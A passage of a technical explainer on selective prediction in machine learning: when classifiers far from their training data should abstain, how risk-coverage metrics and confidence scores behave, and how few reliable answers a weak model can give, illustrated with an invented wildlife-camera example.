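# Selective Prediction and Abstention Far Outside the Training Distribution

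## What is selective prediction, and when is a model far outside its training data?

Selective prediction lets a machine-learning model answer some inputs and decline the rest. An ordinary classifier labels every input, even when the label is little better than a guess. With a selective classifier, the operator can pass the declined inputs to a person or a more expensive model. The idea dates from the 1950s, when Chow (1957) looked for the best possible character-reading machine by assigning weights to its errors, rejections and correct readings.

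Suppose that ecologists train a classifier to name the animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in one nature reserve, then use it in a second reserve. The photographs from the first reserve are the source data and those from the second are the target data. Moves like this are common. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) assembles ten real cases into a benchmark, including recognising 182 animal species across different cameras and detecting tumours across different hospitals.

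### Coverage, accuracy and the curve between them

A selective predictor consists of a predictor, a confidence score and a threshold. The predictor produces an answer, such as the name of a species. The confidence score is a number for that answer, very often the largest probability in the model's output, and the system gives the answer only if the score reaches the threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right, and selective risk is one minus selective accuracy. Full-coverage accuracy, written *a*, is the system's accuracy when it must answer every input.

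The table shows ten invented photographs from the second reserve in order of confidence. Each row gives the results for a threshold that accepts that row and everything above it.

| Photograph | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | right | 10% | 100% | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | wrong | 20% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.91 | right | 30% | 67% | 0.33 |
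| 4 | 0.88 | right | 40% | 75% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.80 | wrong | 50% | 60% | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.74 | wrong | 60% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.66 | right | 70% | 57% | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.59 | wrong | 80% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.52 | wrong | 90% | 44% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.41 | wrong | 100% | 40% | 0.60 |

Accuracy at full coverage is 40%. A threshold of 0.85 accepts four photographs and raises accuracy to 75%. Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve, the standard way to show how a selective predictor performs. Risk usually rises with coverage, but it can also fall. Here the second most confident answer is wrong, which raises risk to 0.50, and risk then falls to 0.25 by the fourth photograph.

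The area under this curve summarizes it in one number. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret the area as the expected selective risk when coverage is chosen uniformly at random. For the ten photographs, it is 0.41. It would be 0.26 if all four right answers came first, and 0.60 on average if the order were random. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) instead joins the points with straight lines and measures the area beneath them, which gives 0.38 on the same table.

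The area improves when a model is right more often, even if its confidence score is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, review several proposed fixes for this problem. One is the AUROC for errors, the probability that a random right answer gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. In the table, the score correctly orders 19 of the 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.79, while random scores would average 0.5. However, a higher AUROC does not always bring a better accuracy–coverage curve.

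Users mostly want to know how many answers are good enough to act on. A reliable subset is a group of answers that someone can pick out without knowing the correct labels and whose accuracy meets a stated target. At a target of 75%, the first four photographs would qualify if the threshold had been fixed at 0.85 beforehand. Choosing the threshold after seeing which answers were right wouldn't show that the subset is reliable. At a target of 90%, only the first photograph would qualify, and one correct answer is hardly evidence of 90% accuracy.

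When a system answers nothing, its selective risk is zero divided by zero. *ShiftGuard* (2026) leaves this undefined rather than setting it to zero, while *Certify or Refuse* (2026) sets it to infinity so that such a system cannot be certified as low-risk.

"Coverage" has a second, unrelated meaning in conformal prediction, a family of methods that return a set of labels instead of a single one. There, it means how often the set contains the true label. Set validity is a less ambiguous name for this. Always listing all 182 species would give perfect set validity but wouldn't help the ecologists narrow down the species, which is why Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, suggests treating an oversized set as an abstention.

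### Chow's rule and the value of silence

The threshold should depend on how bad a mistake is compared with an abstention. Suppose a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and an abstention has a loss of α, a number between 0 and 1. Let *p* be the correctness probability, the probability that the model's answer to this particular input is right. Answering then has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, and abstaining has a loss of α. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when 1 − *p* ≤ α, so Chow's rule is to answer when *p* ≥ 1 − α and abstain otherwise. The decision on one photograph does not change the loss on any other, so following this rule for each photograph also minimizes the total expected loss.

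If the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the system should answer only when the probability that its answer is correct is at least 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same penalty to point out that the exact probability is unnecessary. Once the probability is above 0.8, the decision is the same whether or not it also exceeds 0.88 or 0.96.

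The penalties for errors and abstentions can be hard to specify, so a user may prefer to fix the permitted risk and maximize coverage, or to fix the coverage and minimize risk. Franc and colleagues proved that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's, which is to accept inputs whose expected loss is below a cut-off. Inputs exactly at the cut-off may have to be accepted or rejected at random.

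Never answering is a baseline that is easy to overlook. Under Chow's loss, a system that never answers has an expected loss of α per input. A system with coverage *c* and selective risk *r* has an expected loss of *cr* + (1 − *c*)α, which is lower than α only if *r* is lower than α. Never answering is rarely competitive when a model is 95% accurate, since answering everything has an expected loss of 0.05 per input. At 40% accuracy, answering everything has an expected loss of 0.60, so never answering is better whenever α is below 0.60.

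The ten photographs show how hard it is to beat the baseline of always abstaining. Suppose α = 0.2 and the ecologists treat the confidence scores as probabilities of being correct. Under Chow's rule, they accept the five answers with scores of 0.8 or above, two of which are wrong. The total loss is 3, with 2 from the errors and 1 from the five abstentions. Answering on all ten photographs would have given a loss of 6, and abstaining on all ten would have given a loss of 2.

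### Ranking is not calibration

The rule failed because the confidence scores were too high. They averaged 0.74, but only 40% of the answers were right, so the scores were badly calibrated. Scores are well calibrated when they match the observed frequency of right answers, so that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. Ranking is only the order in which the scores place the answers.

A score can be well calibrated yet useless for separating right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. If a score gives 0.4 to each of ten answers, four of which are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold accepts either all ten or none. If it instead gives 0.99 to the four right answers and 0.90 to the six wrong ones, it is poorly calibrated, because its average is about 0.94 and the true accuracy is 0.40. Yet a threshold of 0.95 accepts exactly the right answers.

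At a fixed coverage, selective prediction depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. Engineers often recalibrate a model by passing its scores through a function fitted on labelled examples. Rabanser and Papernot point out that if this function preserves the order of the scores, the system accepts the same inputs at any given coverage, so its selective accuracy does not change. Recalibration still matters to someone who applies Chow's rule directly, because that rule compares the score with a fixed threshold.

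Bad calibration does spoil the ranking in one situation, when a model is miscalibrated on some inputs and not on others, as Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) note in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. If the classifier receives photographs from both reserves and its scores are inflated only for the second, wrong answers from the second reserve will rank above right answers from the first.

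### What can change between two sites

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. The second reserve is mistier and has different vegetation, but a photograph of a fox should still be labeled "fox". A fixed model is therefore equally likely to be correct on a given photograph in either reserve. Its accuracy falls because the second reserve has more of the kinds of photographs that the model gets wrong in both.

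The proportions of the classes can also change, even if each class looks the same as before. Suppose a blurred silhouette fits two species of deer equally well. If the species are equally common, each has a 50% chance of being the one in the picture. If one becomes nine times as common as the other, its chance rises to 90%. A model that learned the old proportions will misjudge the new chances.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label. Staff at the first reserve might label wolf–dog hybrids "wolf", while staff at the second label them "dog". The same photograph then has a different correct label at each reserve, so no score that depends only on the photograph can detect the shift.

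Finally, the second reserve may contain a species missing from the classifier's list. Any label the classifier gives a photograph of that species will be wrong, so the probability of a correct answer is zero and abstaining is always better.

Real distribution shifts combine these changes. In the wildlife camera data of Koh and colleagues, images from different cameras differ in lighting, colour, camera angle, background and vegetation, as well as in the relative frequencies of the animals.

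### How far is far?

One way to define "far" is by the inputs alone. *Certify or Refuse* assumes that an input's density in the target data is at most *B* times its density in the source data. If the second reserve produces photographs that could never have come from the first, no finite *B* is large enough, and the source data contain no direct evidence about how the model performs on those photographs.

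However, the distance between new inputs and the training data is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose. Koh and colleagues list several real shifts that caused no appreciable loss, including new locations in object recognition for self-driving cars and new users in the rating of reviews. But their tumour classifier averaged 93.2% accuracy on tissue from the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70.3% on tissue from a new one. Earlier work on similar data suggests that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides.

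So lost accuracy has to count as well, though some of the loss may occur because the new site is harder. Wheat heads are harder to detect where they are densely packed, and a detector would do worse in such fields even if it had been trained there. Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the test data fixed and compare a model trained only on source data with one whose training data included some from the target. They could not do this for the tumour classifier, so part of its drop may reflect harder slides. Repeated runs also varied by five or six percentage points.

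In one task, a model looks at microscope images of cells and names which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. It was right 29.9% of the time on images from new laboratory batches, and 39.8% of the time when its training data included images from those batches. Most answers were wrong in both cases, and the shift between batches explains only about ten percentage points of the error. Low accuracy alone therefore does not show that a model is far from its training data. A model is clearly far from its training data when the inputs are unlike that data and its accuracy is also well below what training on target data would have given.

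### Likely errors and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers separate two reasons for abstaining. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) use the term ambiguity rejection for cases where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and label, either because the classes overlap or because the model is too simple in form. More training data of the same kind will not fix either problem. A photograph at dusk that could show either of two deer is ambiguous in this sense. Novelty rejection applies to an input too dissimilar to anything in the training set, such as a photograph of an animal that no camera in the first reserve ever recorded. The border between the two categories is not quite settled, and Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, tie ambiguity to randomness in the data and count a badly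 chosen form of model as a lack of knowledge instead.

A selective predictor finds answers that are likely to be wrong, while an outlier detector finds inputs that do not belong with the training data. These tasks require different information. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a rejector that works as a separate filter in front of the predictor. This rejector is an outlier detector because it can compare a new input with the training set but has no access to the predictor's output, so it cannot learn from the predictor's mistakes.

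Kamath and colleagues call rejecting everything unfamiliar "too conservative", because question-answering models often get a fair share of unfamiliar questions right. The tumour classifier is a stronger example. A perfect outlier detector would reject every slide from the new hospital, including the 70% that the classifier got right. Among the ten photographs, it would reject four right answers along with six wrong ones.

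The objection weakens as accuracy falls. Rejecting every photograph from the second reserve incurs the abstention penalty α on each input, and a selective predictor does better only if it finds answers there whose risk is below α. The tumour classifier has a risk of about 0.30 when it answers everything, so for any α above that, it needs no sorting to do better than rejecting everything. When most answers are wrong, whether it is worth answering any inputs depends on how well the confidence score ranks unfamiliar inputs against one another.

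## How much can abstention achieve when most answers are wrong?

Abstention removes wrong answers without adding right ones, so even with a perfect confidence score, a weak model can answer only a small share of inputs without error. Suppose the ecologists' classifier labels 100,000 photographs from the second reserve and gets 5% of them right. A perfect score would rank those 5,000 right labels above the 95,000 wrong ones, so the ecologists could accept 5% of the labels without error, but any further label they accepted would be wrong.

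### The perfect-ordering bound

Given *N* inputs, the model produces *aN* right answers, and at coverage *c* the system accepts *cN* answers. The right answers among those accepted cannot outnumber the answers accepted, *cN*, or the right answers that exist, *aN*. Dividing the smaller of these by *cN* gives the perfect-ordering bound:

selective accuracy at coverage *c* ≤ min(1, *a*/*c*)

Rabanser derives the bound similarly and notes that a score reaches it by accepting every right answer before any wrong one. At *a* = 5%, the highest possible accuracy is 100% up to 5% coverage, then falls to 50% at 10% coverage and 25% at 20%. Tolerating a few errors allows little more coverage, since coverage cannot exceed *a*/*p* for a target accuracy *p*, or 5.3% when the target is 95%.

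The ceiling also limits how much a perfect score could reduce Chow's loss. A system that accepts exactly the right answers still abstains on everything else, so its loss is (1 − *a*)α per input, compared with α for never answering. A perfect score can therefore reduce the loss from never answering by at most a fraction *a*. With α = 0.2 and *a* = 5%, the loss falls from 0.20 to 0.19 per input.

Ordinary scores fall well short of the ceiling even for fairly accurate models. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, plotted error rate against coverage for both an ordinary and a perfect score, using a network that sorted small images into 100 classes with an error rate of about 29%. With a perfect score, the network would have made no errors up to 71% coverage. With its largest output probability as the score, its error rate was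 about 6% at 50% coverage.

For weaker models, the shortfall can be much worse. Rabanser trained image classifiers with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one training example, but also lowers accuracy. He measured how much coverage each private model could keep while matching the accuracy of a model trained without privacy. On the ten-class image set CIFAR-10, the loosest privacy setting left between 22% and 29% coverage, depending on the confidence score. The strictest setting left 0% for four of the five scores and 4%, give or take 4 points, for the fifth. The perfect-ordering bound cannot explain zero coverage, because *a*/*p* is never smaller than *a*, and these models did get some answers right. The scores did not separate enough of those right answers from the wrong ones.

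### Why a low base rate is so damaging

When wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones, accepting even a tiny share of the wrong ones can swamp the rest. Let TPR be the share of the model's right answers that the system accepts, and FPR the share of its wrong answers that it accepts. Out of all inputs, a fraction *a*·TPR are then accepted and right, and a fraction (1 − *a*)·FPR are accepted and wrong. It follows that

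selective accuracy = *a*·TPR / (*a*·TPR + (1 − *a*)·FPR)

The formula is easier to read as odds. Before selection, the odds that an answer is right are *a*/(1 − *a*). Selection multiplies those odds by TPR/FPR. To reach a target accuracy *p*, the score therefore needs

TPR/FPR ≥ [*p*/(1 − *p*)]·[(1 − *a*)/*a*]

| Full-coverage accuracy | Ratio needed for 90% | Ratio needed for 95% | Ratio needed for 99% |
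|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.25 | 4.75 | 24.75 |
| 50% | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| 20% | 36 | 76 | 396 |
| 5% | 171 | 361 | 1,881 |

To reach 95% accuracy on accepted answers, a model that is right 80% of the time needs a score that accepts right answers at 4.75 times the rate of wrong ones. A model that is right 5% of the time needs a ratio of 361. Even if its score accepted all 5,000 right answers in the ecologists' batch, it could accept only about 263 of the 95,000 wrong ones.

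As an example, suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for wrong answers and 1.47 for right ones. A random right answer then scores higher than a random wrong one 85% of the time, so the AUROC for errors is 0.85, which is respectable. The table applies several thresholds to this score.

| Full-coverage accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
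|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.5% | 64% | 54% | 95% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 5.2% | 0.36% | 73% |
| 5% | 0.0003% | 0.12% | 0.006% | 95% |

If the model is right on 80% of inputs, the system can answer more than half of them and be right 95% of the time when it answers. The same threshold gives 20% selective accuracy when the model is right on only 5% of inputs. Raising the threshold until one in a thousand wrong answers gets through increases selective accuracy to 73%, but the system then answers only 0.36% of photographs. To reach 95%, it would have to answer only about six photographs in 100,000.

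The last row depends on the extreme tails of the two normal curves, where real scores may behave quite differently. The example is still a rough guide to how good a score would have to be. Under the same assumptions, accepting half of the right answers at 95% selective accuracy would require an AUROC of about 0.98.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Average accuracy limits how much abstention can achieve, but it does not determine whether there is a subset of inputs that the model answers reliably. Two models can both be right 10% of the time and differ in this respect. A uniform model has a 10% chance of being right on every input, perhaps because every photograph is so blurred that ten species are equally plausible. A patchy model is always right on one tenth of the inputs and always wrong on the rest.

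For both models, the perfect-ordering bound allows an error-free subset of up to 10% of the inputs. The patchy model can reach this bound if its score separates the inputs it handles well from the rest. For the uniform model, nothing in the photographs distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so any score computed from the photographs selects answers that are right 10% of the time on average, whatever the threshold.

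Low accuracy alone cannot rule out selective prediction. Its success depends on how the probability of a correct answer varies from input to input, and whether the confidence score follows that variation. Reaching 95% accuracy on the answered inputs requires a group of inputs on which the model's average probability of being correct is at least 95%. If no such group exists, a better confidence score cannot meet the target.

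Rabanser and Papernot define the selective-classification gap at coverage *c* as the perfect-ordering bound minus the selective accuracy that the system actually achieves. They attribute the gap to five causes:

- Bayes noise: the input does not determine the label, so even the best possible classifier makes mistakes.
- Approximation error: the model falls short of that best classifier.
- Ranking error: the score puts inputs with a low correctness probability ahead of inputs with a high one.
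- Statistical noise: a finite test set gives an imprecise estimate.
- Practical slack: training stops short of the best fit, or the data shift between training and use.

Their appendix divides the gap exactly into two parts, using a ranking that sorts inputs by their true probability of being answered correctly. No score based on the inputs can do better than this ranking. The first part is the perfect-ordering bound minus this ranking's accuracy, which no ranking could recover. The second part is this ranking's accuracy minus the accuracy actually achieved, which the score loses by misordering inputs.

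If both models above use random scores at 10% coverage, each has a selective accuracy of 10% and a gap of 90 percentage points. The uniform model's gap is entirely unrecoverable, while the patchy model's gap comes entirely from misordering, so a better score could close it without changing the model's answers.

Misordered confidence scores can keep a classifier from reaching a low error rate, however often it abstains. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, found that the selective risk of one ImageNet classifier, trained to sort photographs into a thousand classes, never fell below 5% at any coverage. At low coverage, the risk rose as the system became more selective. When they replaced the confidence score with another calculated from the same outputs, without retraining the network, it reached a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage. This is encouraging for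 anyone with a good classifier and a poor confidence score, but the network was already accurate, so there were many correct answers to select.

Rabanser and Papernot also tested some of the five causes separately. On a synthetic problem with two crescent-shaped classes, they added Bayes noise by making the crescents overlap more, and the accuracy–coverage curve fell. More flexible models came closer to the bound, both on the crescents and on real image sets. The gap to the bound widened as they shifted the test data further from the training data.

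The paper's main theorem goes beyond the exact split and states that, ignoring statistical noise, the gap is at most the sum of the Bayes, approximation and ranking terms. However, this bound can fail as stated. For two classes, the approximation term is the average absolute difference between the probability that the model is right and the probability that the true label is class 1. If the classifier always predicts class 1, these probabilities are equal, so the approximation term is zero however bad the classifier is.

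Suppose that class 1 has a 10% chance on every input. The classifier is equally likely to be right on every input, so the ranking term is also zero. The best classifier would always predict the other class and be wrong 10% of the time, so the Bayes term is 0.1 and the theorem limits the gap to at most 0.1. But the classifier is right on only 10% of any subset it selects, and the perfect-ordering bound is 100% at any coverage up to 10%. The true gap at those coverages is therefore 0.9.

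A related step in the proof is also wrong. An average accuracy of *a* does not imply that the model is certain to be right on at least a fraction *a* of inputs, and the uniform model is a counterexample. One repair is to define approximation error as the accuracy lost relative to the best possible classifier, and to average both that term and the Bayes term over the inputs that the ideal ranking would accept. In the example, the terms become 0.8 and 0.1, which add up to the true gap. The five causes are still a useful checklist, but the published terms are unreliable as the proposed "error budget", particularly for a classifier that is usually wrong.

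### What a single summary number hides

The AUROC for errors does not depend on how often the model is right. In the worked example, the AUROC was 0.85 in both cases, but at a 95% target the model could answer half the inputs in one and almost none in the other. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to AUROC for this reason in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*.

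The full ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR at every threshold, holds much more information than the area under it. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that if two models have the same accuracy, one has the better ROC curve throughout if and only if it has the better risk–coverage curve throughout. The two curves are linked because full-coverage accuracy, TPR and FPR together determine both coverage and selective accuracy. The area is less informative because it combines the few thresholds that matter for a weak model with many that don't.

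For a model that is right 5% of the time, two scores can have the same AUROC of 0.85 but allow very different selective accuracy. The picking score ranks 70% of the right answers above everything else and orders the rest at random, so the model can answer 3.5% of inputs without error. The weeding score ranks 70% of the wrong answers below everything else and orders the rest at random. Its selective accuracy never gets above 15%, because the top group still includes wrong answers to 28.5% of all inputs and right answers to only 5%.

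If accuracy at full coverage were 80%, the difference would be much smaller. The picking score would still yield a subset with no errors, and the weeding score would reach 93% accuracy.

When accuracy is low, it largely determines the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). Geifman and colleagues show that the lowest possible area for a model with error rate *r* is approximately *r* + (1 − *r*)ln(1 − *r*). For a model that is right 5% of the time, a confidence score that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one therefore has an area of 0.80, which would be very poor for an ordinary classifier. Random ordering gives 0.95.

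Geifman and colleagues subtract the lowest possible area to make comparisons between problems fairer. The result equals the selective-classification gap averaged over all coverages, but it still depends on accuracy. By the same formula, a random score has an excess area of −*a* ln *a*, which is 0.09 at 90% accuracy, 0.35 at 50% and 0.15 at 5%. The random score thus appears to improve as accuracy falls from 50% to 5%. A difference in excess area between two models of different accuracy therefore can't be attributed to ranking alone, which also complicates the experiments on noise and model flexibility.

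Traub and colleagues propose another area, the AUGRC. At each threshold it uses the share of all inputs that receive a wrong answer, rather than the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For right-or-wrong answers, they derive the formula

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC)·*a*·(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)²

The AUGRC is half the probability that, for two inputs drawn at random, the model is either wrong on both, or wrong on one and more confident in that answer than in its correct one. At 5% accuracy, the model is wrong on both inputs in about 90% of draws, and the confidence score doesn't affect how those draws count toward the AUGRC.

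| Score, at 5% full-coverage accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC | AURC | Highest selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.451 | 0.80 | 100% |
| Picking | 0.85 | 0.458 | 0.83 | 100% |
| Weeding | 0.85 | 0.458 | 0.90 | 15% |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 5% |

The AUGRC is the same for the picking score and the weeding score because it depends only on AUROC and accuracy. A model with 10% accuracy and random scores also gets an AUGRC of 0.450, marginally better than a model with 5% accuracy and perfect scores. Someone who needs to act on the answers would choose the second model, because it can answer 5% of inputs without error, while the first model's accuracy stays at about 10% however often it abstains.

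Traub and colleagues criticize the AURC for giving too much weight to confident errors. On CIFAR-10, they found that the AURC was better for a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking, because the other method had made a few very confident mistakes. Many of those mistakes were on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Their objection is sound for comparing methods across all thresholds. But a reliable subset of a weak model's answers consists entirely of its most confident ones, and the weight on confident errors lets the AURC separate the picking score from the weeding score.

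An average over all coverages is a poor guide here, because a weak model has no right answers left to add over most of the range. Cattelan and Silva describe a more direct measure, the highest coverage at which a model achieves a specified accuracy. They also warn that when two risk–coverage curves cross, users cannot tell from the AURC which model is better at the operating point they need. For a model that is mostly wrong, the coverage at the target accuracy is the figure to report, along with the number of accepted answers it is based on.

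### The cost of checking a small subset

That number matters because a small subset can look reliable by luck. Suppose the ecologists fix a threshold, collect fresh photographs and check the accepted answers against the correct labels. They want to claim with 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted answers is below 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the probability of no errors in *n* independent answers would be 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 0.05 at *n* = 59, so they need 59 accepted answers with no errors.

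At 1% coverage, a randomly chosen test set would need about 5,900 labelled photographs to supply those 59 answers. If unlabelled photographs are plentiful, the ecologists can run the classifier first and label only the photographs it accepts. They would then need only 59 labels, but still about 5,900 photographs from the second reserve.

Each error raises the number of accepted answers needed to support the same claim, to 93 with one error and 124 with two. A subset only slightly better than its target will usually fail the test. Even if its true accuracy is 99%, the chance that 59 answers are all correct is only about 55%.

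Rabanser and Papernot recommend exact binomial intervals of this kind for setting cautious thresholds. The statistical term in their theorem is less helpful for small subsets because it shrinks with the size of the whole test set, regardless of coverage. Selective accuracy can be estimated only from accepted answers, so at 1% coverage, a test set of 5,900 gives an estimate based on 59 cases.

If the ecologists try twenty thresholds on the same photographs and report the one with no errors, the 95% confidence no longer holds, because the more thresholds they try, the more likely one is to avoid errors by chance. They can instead choose the threshold on one labelled set and test it on another, or use a stricter calculation that allows for the search. Either way, the result applies only to photographs drawn in the same way as the test set, and a threshold fixed in the first reserve may accept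 a very different share of photographs in the second.

Testing a very small subset can take more effort than its answers justify. In the worked example, the model with 5% accuracy reached 95% selective accuracy at a coverage of 0.006%. Finding 59 accepted answers at that coverage would take nearly a million photographs, and if the true accuracy were exactly 95%, the chance that all 59 were right would be only about 5%.

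## Why does confidence mislead far from the training data?

Far from the training data, several mechanisms can push up a model's confidence in wrong answers, sometimes above its confidence in right ones.

### No probability for "none of these"

Most neural classifiers end with the softmax function. The network first computes one number per class, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits *f*₁ to *f*_K into probabilities:

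probability of class *k* = exp(*f*_k) / (exp(*f*₁) + … + exp(*f*_K))

These probabilities always add up to one across the network's classes. Suppose the ecologists' classifier had only three classes, fox, badger and hare, and a porcupine walked past the camera. Softmax would still divide all the probability among those three. A score of 96% for "badger" would mean, at best, that a badger is by far the most likely of the three.

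Softmax probabilities also depend only on the differences between logits, so the overall level of the logits is lost. Logits of 12, 8 and 8 give the first class 96%, and so do logits of 2, −2 and −2. If an odd photograph produced weak evidence for every species, the probabilities wouldn't show it.

Softmax can still express low confidence, for example by giving each of 182 species a probability of about 0.5%. But ordinary training rarely favors such an even spread, because every training photograph has one of the known labels and the loss falls as the probability of that label approaches one. Confidence on unfamiliar photographs therefore depends on how the logits happen to extend beyond the training data.

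### Why ReLU networks grow more confident with distance

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the confidence of ReLU networks, a common type of network, approaches 100% as an input moves farther out in almost any direction. These networks are built from units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero.

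For any input, some of these units are on and the rest are off. As long as that pattern stays the same, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided convex regions, each with one such function per class.

Now take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves outward along a straight ray. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it, so the ray crosses only finitely many boundaries and then stays in one region for good. In that last region, the logit of class *k* is *s*_kα + *b*_k, for some slope *s*_k and constant *b*_k. The class with the steepest slope eventually takes the lead, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. Its probability is

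1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−lead) over all other classes)

and every term in the sum shrinks towards zero, so the probability approaches one.

With two classes, slopes of 0.3 and 0.1, and constants of 0 and 1, the first class's lead is 0.2α − 1. Its probability is then 50% at α = 5, 95% at α = 20 and 99.99% at α = 50. Engineers sometimes reduce confidence by dividing all the logits by a constant, known as the temperature. The probability then rises more slowly with α but still approaches 100%.

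The argument requires a single class to have the steepest slope. Ties affect almost no directions unless two classes have linear formulas in the final region that differ at most in their constants, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. They also prove that radial basis function networks behave in the opposite way. The logits of these networks depend on how close the input is to stored training points, so the class probabilities become nearly equal when the input is far from all of them. High confidence far from the training data therefore depends on the architecture. The proof of high confidence doesn't extend to transformers either, because their attention layers don't reduce to linear formulas within regions.

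Pixel values in real images have a minimum and a maximum, so the ray soon leaves the space of valid images. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, the median scaling factor was 8.1. When they then forced the pixel values back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

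The theorem is only a rough guide to how mist or new vegetation in a new reserve will affect confidence, because these changes do not multiply every pixel by the same factor. It also concerns confidence rather than accuracy, and the predicted label may still be correct, as when a photograph of a fox is made somewhat brighter. But it does show that confidence need not fall with distance from the training data. Far enough along a ray, the network is more confident about a more distant input than a nearer one, whether or not its prediction is right.

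### New inputs in an old class's region

An input can get a high confidence score without being extreme. A classifier assigns a label to every point in the input space, including regions where it had no training data. If reddish fur was enough to tell foxes from the other animals in the first reserve, the "fox" region may extend to anything with reddish fur. A dhole, a reddish wild dog that never lived there, could then fall well inside that region.

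Hein and colleagues showed their CIFAR-10 network photographs of house numbers, for which every possible answer is wrong. Its average confidence was 80%, compared with 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, a drop too small to be of much use. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers. In an equal mix of the two, at most about 53% of the accepted answers would be right, although the network is 91% accurate on CIFAR-10 alone.

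They also tried training the network to spread its probabilities evenly on noise images, including the nearby variations on which it was most confident. This reduced average confidence on house numbers from 80% to 26% without hurting accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects, average confidence was 76% both before and after. Such training can evidently lower confidence on images that look nothing like the training set. The ecologists face the harder case of an unfamiliar animal in a familiar sort of photograph.

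### Why agreement between models proves little

A natural response is to train several models and trust them only when they agree. How strongly agreement indicates a correct answer depends on whether the models' errors are independent. Suppose five models each choose among 182 species, are each right 10% of the time, and spread their wrong answers evenly over the other 181. If their errors were independent, all five would agree on the right label about once in 100,000 photographs. They would agree on a wrong label far less often, so unanimous answers would be right about 18,000 times as often as wrong. If the models always agreed, unanimous answers would be right only 10% of the time.

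Models trained on the same photographs are likely to share some of their errors. If reddish fur separates foxes from everything else in the training set, five networks with different random starting weights can all learn to rely on it, and all five will then label a dhole, a reddish wild dog, as a fox. Disagreements between the networks reflect what the training data left unsettled, so they are unlikely to reveal a misleading pattern that the data strongly support.

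*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) tests regression models, which predict a number. Each method gave an interval that was adjusted to contain the true value 90% of the time on held-out data from the training distribution. In one task, models counted cells in synthetic microscope images. With no shift, about 90% of the intervals contained the true count. When a single model that also predicted its own variance was trained on images with 50 to 150 cells and tested on images with 1 to 200, the share fell to about 54%. It was about 59% for an ensemble of five such models, which widens the interval when its members disagree.

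If the test counts were evenly spread and the ensemble's intervals still contained the true count for 90% of images within the training range, they contained it for only about a quarter of the images outside that range. The five models must often have been wrong there without disagreeing enough to show it. Ensembles performed best overall among the five basic methods that Gustafsson and colleagues compared, so disagreement is informative, but agreement far from the training data is weak evidence that the models are right.

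The benchmark also included six real datasets. Satellite images from new African countries caused only a small loss, and between 82% and 89% of the intervals for local wealth still contained the true value. When models were trained to estimate the volume of a heart chamber on contracted hearts and tested on full ones, 60% to 80% of the intervals contained the true value.

Gustafsson and colleagues then let the model decline inputs when its internal features for them were unlike those for the training set. This worked almost perfectly on the synthetic cell images, where the model declined 46% of the inputs and the share of intervals containing the true count rose from 54% to 89%. On the heart images it declined 29% of the inputs, but the share rose only from 73% to 75%. They could not explain why the synthetic and real data differed so much. These tests measure whether intervals are wide enough,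 not whether they rank predictions correctly, but on the heart images the declined predictions were evidently not much worse than those the model kept.

### When abstention lowers accuracy

Whether a higher threshold helps depends on how confidence is distributed among right and wrong answers. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, combine confidence and correctness into a single quantity, the margin, which equals the confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. They measure confidence on a scale that starts at zero, so a margin of 3 is a confident right answer, −3 is a confident mistake, and a margin near zero is a guess.

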